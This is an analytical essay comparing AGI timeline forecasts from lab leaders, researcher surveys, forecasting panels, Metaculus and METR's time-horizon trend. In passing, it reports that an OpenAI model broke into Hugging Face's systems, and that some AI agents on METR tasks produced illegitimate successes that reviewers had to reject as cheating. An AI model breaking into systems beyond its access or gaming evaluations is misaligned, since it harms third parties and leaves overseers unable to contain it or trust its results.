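Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to "building full general intelligence" for its products and wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight", but gave no date for either. Leaders of Chinese labs have also tended to be vague about timing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real goal.

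### Researchers who expected a longer wait

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He defined AGI much as OpenAI does, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He thought AI agents were not yet intelligent enough to work like employees, could not use computers properly, and could not remember what they learned on the job. Astra has since removed much of the objection about computer use. The memory problem was still on Hassabis's list in April 2026.

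Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, estimated in November 2025 that a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman was 5 to 20 years away. He thought that models generalise much worse than people, who can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, and that making models larger would no longer be enough. On this view, models need a better way of learning, and it is hard to predict when somebody will find one.

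Yann LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence because text does not teach them how the physical world works or how to plan actions in it. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. His view contradicts Brockman's claim that text models will lead to AGI. Hassabis is somewhere in between, since he is optimistic about the date but includes modelling the physical world among the missing abilities.

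Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of AiEnsured, gave NDTV a different reason for doubt in May 2026, arguing that developers were running short of original training data as AI-generated text spread. This may become a problem, but it did not visibly slow progress in the following months, when scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply.

Gary Marcus has often argued that language models are too unreliable to count as general intelligence. In December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing long programs without bugs and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The bet is more informative than most predictions because the two men agreed on the tasks, the deadline and how to judge the result.

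When Brockman announced the AGI era, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would rule out AGI under Hassabis's definition, which requires every human ability. They would matter much less under OpenAI's charter, since few employers pay for such tasks. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised the common objection that AGI has no stable definition.

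### How much the forecasts are worth

Lab leaders have information that outsiders lack. The day before Astra's release, Altman said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". When he predicts what OpenAI will have in four months, he is mostly describing models that already exist or are being trained. This advantage shrinks for longer-term predictions. No current experiment can show whether a missing breakthrough will take two years or eight, and Altman's estimate may be no better than Sutskever's.

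Leaders also have reasons to give early dates. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI, and researchers would rather join the lab that will get there first. Information Age put OpenAI's value at more than $852 billion in September and reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh said that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Anthropic filed a draft for its own share sale in early June, around the time of Amodei's essay. Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May. Sceptics can have a financial stake too, since LeCun and Sutskever run start-ups that are worth more if today's methods are not enough to reach AGI.

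A forecast is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within three years, and a lab leader then predicts that it will arrive in that time. If the leader would make this prediction with 90% probability when AGI is that close and 60% probability when it isn't, the observer should raise their estimate only to 39%. If the 60% were instead 18%, because predicting AGI too early was embarrassing or harmful to the leader, the observer should raise it to 68%.

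Leaders' predictions are not independent evidence, because the leaders look at similar results, read each other's interviews and compete for the same investors. If four leaders with the 90% and 60% figures made their predictions independently, the observer's estimate would rise from 30% to about 68%. Because they don't, the right increase is smaller. Predictions that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more attention. For example, Hassabis gained little by saying in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, while his competitors were giving shorter estimates.

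### Do warnings fit the charge of hype?

Some lab leaders attach warnings to their forecasts. Amodei used his June estimate to argue for binding rules that would apply to Anthropic itself. Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and that safety work would probably limit how fast OpenAI could move. Critics often dismiss early dates as marketing, but that explanation fits these forecasts less well than it fits cheerful predictions aimed at customers.

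Warnings can also help a company, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and a lab that asks for rules may get to help write them. In May, Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was at the "foothills of singularity". He has since acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That is a reason to give less weight to his choice of words, but he did not say that he had shifted his dates for effect. He can hardly be trying to get laws passed quickly, since he also argues that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

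Altman's tone changes with his audience. Four days after the "sobering" interview, he told Axios that Astra gave anyone starting a company "genius-level employees". The Next Web pointed out the contrast in *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*. On November 30, OpenAI published an essay calling for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The next day, Altman spoke at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, which sells OpenAI's models. Business Standard reported him saying that the next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He expected very fast progress on both days but changed the emphasis, as one would expect from someone who believes the forecast and also has something to sell.

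Actions that cost money are better evidence than warnings. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman said that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and delayed a major training run after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A company that was only pretending to have dangerously capable models would have had little reason to do this. But the break-in had already shown that the models were hard to contain, so the pause is better evidence of present risks than of AGI arriving on any particular date.

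The leaders probably believe most of what they predict. Hassabis recalled to McDowell (2026) that in 2010 he was telling investors DeepMind would "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which mostly confused them. But someone who thought AGI was a century away is unlikely to have founded a company to build it, so the heads of these labs would be unusually optimistic even if none of them had money at stake.

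## Surveys and forecasting panels

On average, surveyed researchers expect human-level AI later than lab leaders do, often by decades. Their estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The best evidence of this comes from the largest survey described here, because its organisers tried several wordings.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would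 adopt, and to ignore roles such as jury member, in which being human is itself an advantage.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved thirteen years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 survey and this one.

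The method of averaging also matters. Suppose three respondents give a 90%, a 20% and a 10% chance of arrival by 2040. The mean is 40%, but the median is 20%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 data, finds that switching from the mean to the median has a large effect, but expresses very low confidence that the median is better. It recommends with much more confidence that anyone reporting the results show the range of individual answers. Some respondents expected high-level machine intelligence within a few years, and others expected it to take hundreds of years. Few seemed to realise how far apart they were, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

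### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The 2022 forecast had put the same chance at 2164.

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart, but they suggest several possible reasons:

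- Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job that they thought would be among the last to go.
- Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.
- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
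- Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

Thinking about particular jobs probably explains part of the gap. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents gave a 25% chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These estimates are inconsistent, because "every task" includes an AI researcher's work. It may be easier to think of obstacles to replacing a surgeon or a colleague than to replacing workers in general. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own.

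The answers also depended on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. They gave half of the respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the matching years. They gave the other half dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. Respondents who supplied years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Seeing "50 years" in the question may make a distant date seem more reasonable. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so the published figure weights them equally.

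The 2047 date therefore depends partly on the survey's design. If Grace and colleagues had asked only about occupations, the headline date would have fallen in the next century. The change since 2022 is more trustworthy than the date, because the wording stayed almost the same. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 37 years the 2022 survey found with both forms combined.

### Surveys since 2023

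AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the new dates, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the size of each survey:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
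| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Both dates moved closer again, but they were still 56 years apart. The answers were also well over a year old when they came out. The respondents had not seen any models from 2025 or 2026, so 2042 is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

In a small, more recent poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

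With 103 people, random error alone could shift that total by about nine percentage points in either direction. Of the respondents, 52.4% also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed both that a breakthrough was necessary and that AGI would arrive within five years or was already here. The poll was held about a month after OpenAI announced the "AGI era", which may have influenced some answers.

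The forecasts of 2042 and of the next few years rest on different definitions, so the gap between them does not show that researchers moved their forecasts. The Cybernews definition does not require a machine to do every task, be cheaper than a person or do physical work. Even the abbreviation HLMI has different meanings in different surveys. In a 2019 survey of researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for machines that together beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In an open forecasting survey about 2025, it meant AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That survey's median forecast was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but its participants had chosen to spend time forecasting AI.

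### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), monthly in a project planned to last three years. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. Superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public answer the same questions. The topics change each month. For example, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits such as longer lives.

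The panel's AGI forecasts come from its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
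- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert put it at 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. Including it brings the overall chance by 2050 to about 40% (80% × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. A footnote on the same page describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and anyone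 using it would probably give a later date.

Superforecasters were a little ahead of the experts on AGI, and both groups expected much faster progress than the public:

| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | |
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

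The lengths of the software tasks are based on how long a human expert takes to do them. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By early May, AI had therefore passed the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the other groups' forecasts.

Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts have. In two surveys nine months apart, participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Portfolio reports that, across all the panel's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases. It also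 reports that the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading labs.

In an early LEAP wave, participants estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. Their average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises that reading. A participant might answer 25% because they see a one-in-four chance of rapid progress that everybody would recognise, or because they are sure progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its text, as a reader notes below its *Introducing LEAP*. The later AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

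Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had a different complaint about the fifth wave, which included a question on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company objected that the institute's short summary made the superforecasters sound "bullish" and left out the caution in the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the full text is a safer source than the summary for any of these forecasts.

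### What has to happen on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and the site combines them. It has two main questions about AGI, each of which defines it by a list of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) requires one system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
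- Score at least 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

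These requirements are not hard by current standards, but some are awkward to satisfy. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. Developers also have little reason to spend time on a 1984 video game.

The rules for Metaculus' question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* exclude a collection of specialised programs. A system can qualify through either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from its developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system's abilities, so the voters could decide that weak AGI arrived months or years before their vote.

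The stronger question drops the word "weakly" and sets harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria for another forecasting site:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine.
- Control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.
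- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each subject.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, on the first attempt.

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a 25% chance by November 2027 and a 75% chance by December 2041. More than 1,700 people had taken part. A March 2026 copy of the page, in Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, shows a median of September 2032. The median had moved only two months later in the seven months between, although the models had improved a great deal.

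Robotics may be the reason, since leading language models can already do well on exam questions and interview problems, and the model car is probably now among the hardest conditions to meet. A system that could do every office job but could not handle small plastic parts would fail. However, a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do a job for a month, because none of the tests involves long projects or colleagues. The median date of 2032 is a forecast for this combination of tests, and it could be too late or too early for AGI by another definition.

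### The chance of arrival by the end of 2031

Some of these forecasts also imply a probability for the next five years:

| Who answered, and when | What has to arrive | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | About 25% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply | Under 10% |
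| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations | Under 20% |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | A system that passes the four stronger tests | Just under 50% |
| Open forecasting survey about 2025 | AI that beats humans at every cognitive task | Over 50% |
| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks | 66% of respondents expect it |

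The LEAP figure is an upper limit, because the experts' answers imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The Cybernews figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. If the respondents who thought AGI already existed were certain of it, those who expected it within five years gave it a 51% chance, and everybody else gave it 10%, the average probability would be 48%, close to the Metaculus forecast.

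Differences in definition explain only part of the remaining spread. LEAP's standard is lower than AI Impacts' in that it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered more than two years later, after rapid progress, yet they gave a lower probability. The two groups must therefore differ in their expectations or in how they approached the question. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes similar disagreement on a smaller scale, where people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

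### Who chooses to answer

People who think AGI is near may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. This seems to have happened in an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the older survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and that this group was the most willing to reply. Only 29 respondents were among the 100 most cited researchers in AI. The median date for human-level AI was 2040 in the conference group and 2050 among the highly cited researchers.

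AI Impacts tries to prevent this bias by writing to every author it can reach, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paying people to take part. Grace reports in *FAQ* that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. The remaining bias may make the forecast dates too late, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence eleven years earlier than the rest but were only 84% as likely as average to take part.

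Staff at the leading labs are probably a bigger omission. The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 survey, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies were under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) shows how different such people's views can be from the public's. In its survey, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

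Anthropic's staff see new models early and use them heavily. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults reported that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. But the survey cannot separate what the staff have learned at work from what they believed when they joined.

### Are AI experts good at forecasting?

Training a model is a different skill from predicting when a field will reach a goal. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents have no special training in forecasting and that specialists in other fields have often predicted badly. Averaging many poor guesses can still give an accurate estimate if some are too early and others too late, but it does not correct for wording that pushes everyone in the same direction, as "every occupation" apparently did.

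Superforecasters have forecast well, but mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. They can learn from their mistakes on those questions, but nobody has had such feedback on when AGI will arrive. Their skill in other fields also may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most.

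Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people in the open survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well, so accuracy on short-term questions about AI does not show whose AGI date is best. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how long it will take to get from high scores to a machine that can do most human work.

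## Extrapolating from measured progress

Some forecasters measure how fast AI has improved and assume the trend will continue. Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for this because models soon solve nearly all of a test, and their scores on the next, harder one are not comparable (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). METR instead graded every task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which an AI agent usually finishes several times faster.

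### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
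3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *k* is how steeply success falls, then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*).

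GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points give a *k* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty ones.

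Part of the gap may come from mistakes adding up over a long task, an idea that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores. If every extra minute carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's was less than a fifth, so it failed at short tasks more often than this rule predicts. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

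### The latest horizons

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's later fit for models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*, 2026).

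The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval is 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show clearly where its limit was. METR had enlarged its task set only that January, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and found mostly small changes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

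When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The old task suite therefore cannot measure the newest models' 50% horizons. The suite's results on long tasks also need checking by hand. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate.

METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

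### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a target is

*T* = *d* × log₂(target / current horizon),

where *d* is the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months at four months per doubling, or 24 months at seven. A working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings.

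| Starting horizon | To a work month, *d* = 4 | To a work month, *d* = 7 | To a work year, *d* = 4 | To a work year, *d* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (limit of METR's old suite) | 14 months | 24 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 12 hours (Opus 4.6, 50% success) | 15 months | 27 months | 30 months | 52 months |
| 3.1 hours (Mythos Preview, 80% success) | 23 months | 40 months | 37 months | 65 months |

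A projection starting from the release of Opus 4.6 has AI succeeding at month-long software tasks half the time by spring 2027 or spring 2028, and at year-long ones between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The uncertainty in the starting point matters about as much as the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months and the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was between 5 and 66 hours, AI would reach the month-long milestone between 5 and 20 months after that release.

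Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

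Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell in that easy range, but later progress did not. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Even with the lowest plausible figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time was under five months.

A small, steady change in the doubling time has a large effect on long forecasts. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, seven take 38 months. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. But past data cannot settle whether the doubling time will stay constant once AI does much of the work of improving AI.

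### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project tried to include this effect in its model. The model's central quantity is "effective compute", training compute adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of a lab's coding and later more of the work of choosing which experiments to run, a skill the modellers call research taste. This speeds up research, which produces better algorithms and raises effective compute again.

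The forecasts use three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so capable that a lab would rather rely only on AI than have the world's best human researchers without it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's version of AGI, matches top experts at almost all mental work.

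The group moved its AGI dates later during 2025, then moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. The newer revisions mostly concern the other two milestones:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
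| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mainly from new METR results. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time as 4 months, down from 5.5. He also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. By the formula above, that removes log₂ 3 (about 1.6) doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

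In August the group began relying less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It gave most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. In a simplified version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

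The November change was much larger and was based mostly on a study of Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined an internal index that combines scores from many tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index rose by about 29 points a year from October 2025, up from about 15. METR estimated that progress had accelerated 1.9-fold, though other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

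METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

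Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This figure counts 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, or about 0.7. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which is a significant assumption now that several lab leaders are calling for a slowdown.

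Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use data from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. The full model gives a median of February 2027, but only after the modellers discard every simulation that does not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. The February date therefore comes from the extreme tail of the model's earlier results, and Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

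### What critics found

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for having 33 parameters and depending too much on a few of them. Changing the assumption about whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, does not use time horizons in this way, and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. AI Futures' switch to coding uplift in August partly answers the criticism, since it was made for much the same reasons. But estimates of uplift depend on surveys of lab employees, who may overrate how much AI helps them.

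FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected. More recently, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that forecasts should move earlier but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought people should have learned most of this months earlier from what the labs were already reporting.

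The evidence from Anthropic also has weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The writer Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's view of computing power, and the redactions make it difficult for outsiders to judge which is right.

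Direct experiments, mostly with older models, show smaller effects. In one experiment, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. People had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

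METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests that newer models help more. People working with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to an older model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

### Compute, power and data

A trend can also slow because its inputs run short. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It considered electricity and chip supply the tightest limits. In separate work that year, it expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text some time between 2026 and 2032. Lifland thinks including data limits in the AI Futures model would probably make its forecast dates a little later, at least where AI-written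 text is a poor substitute.

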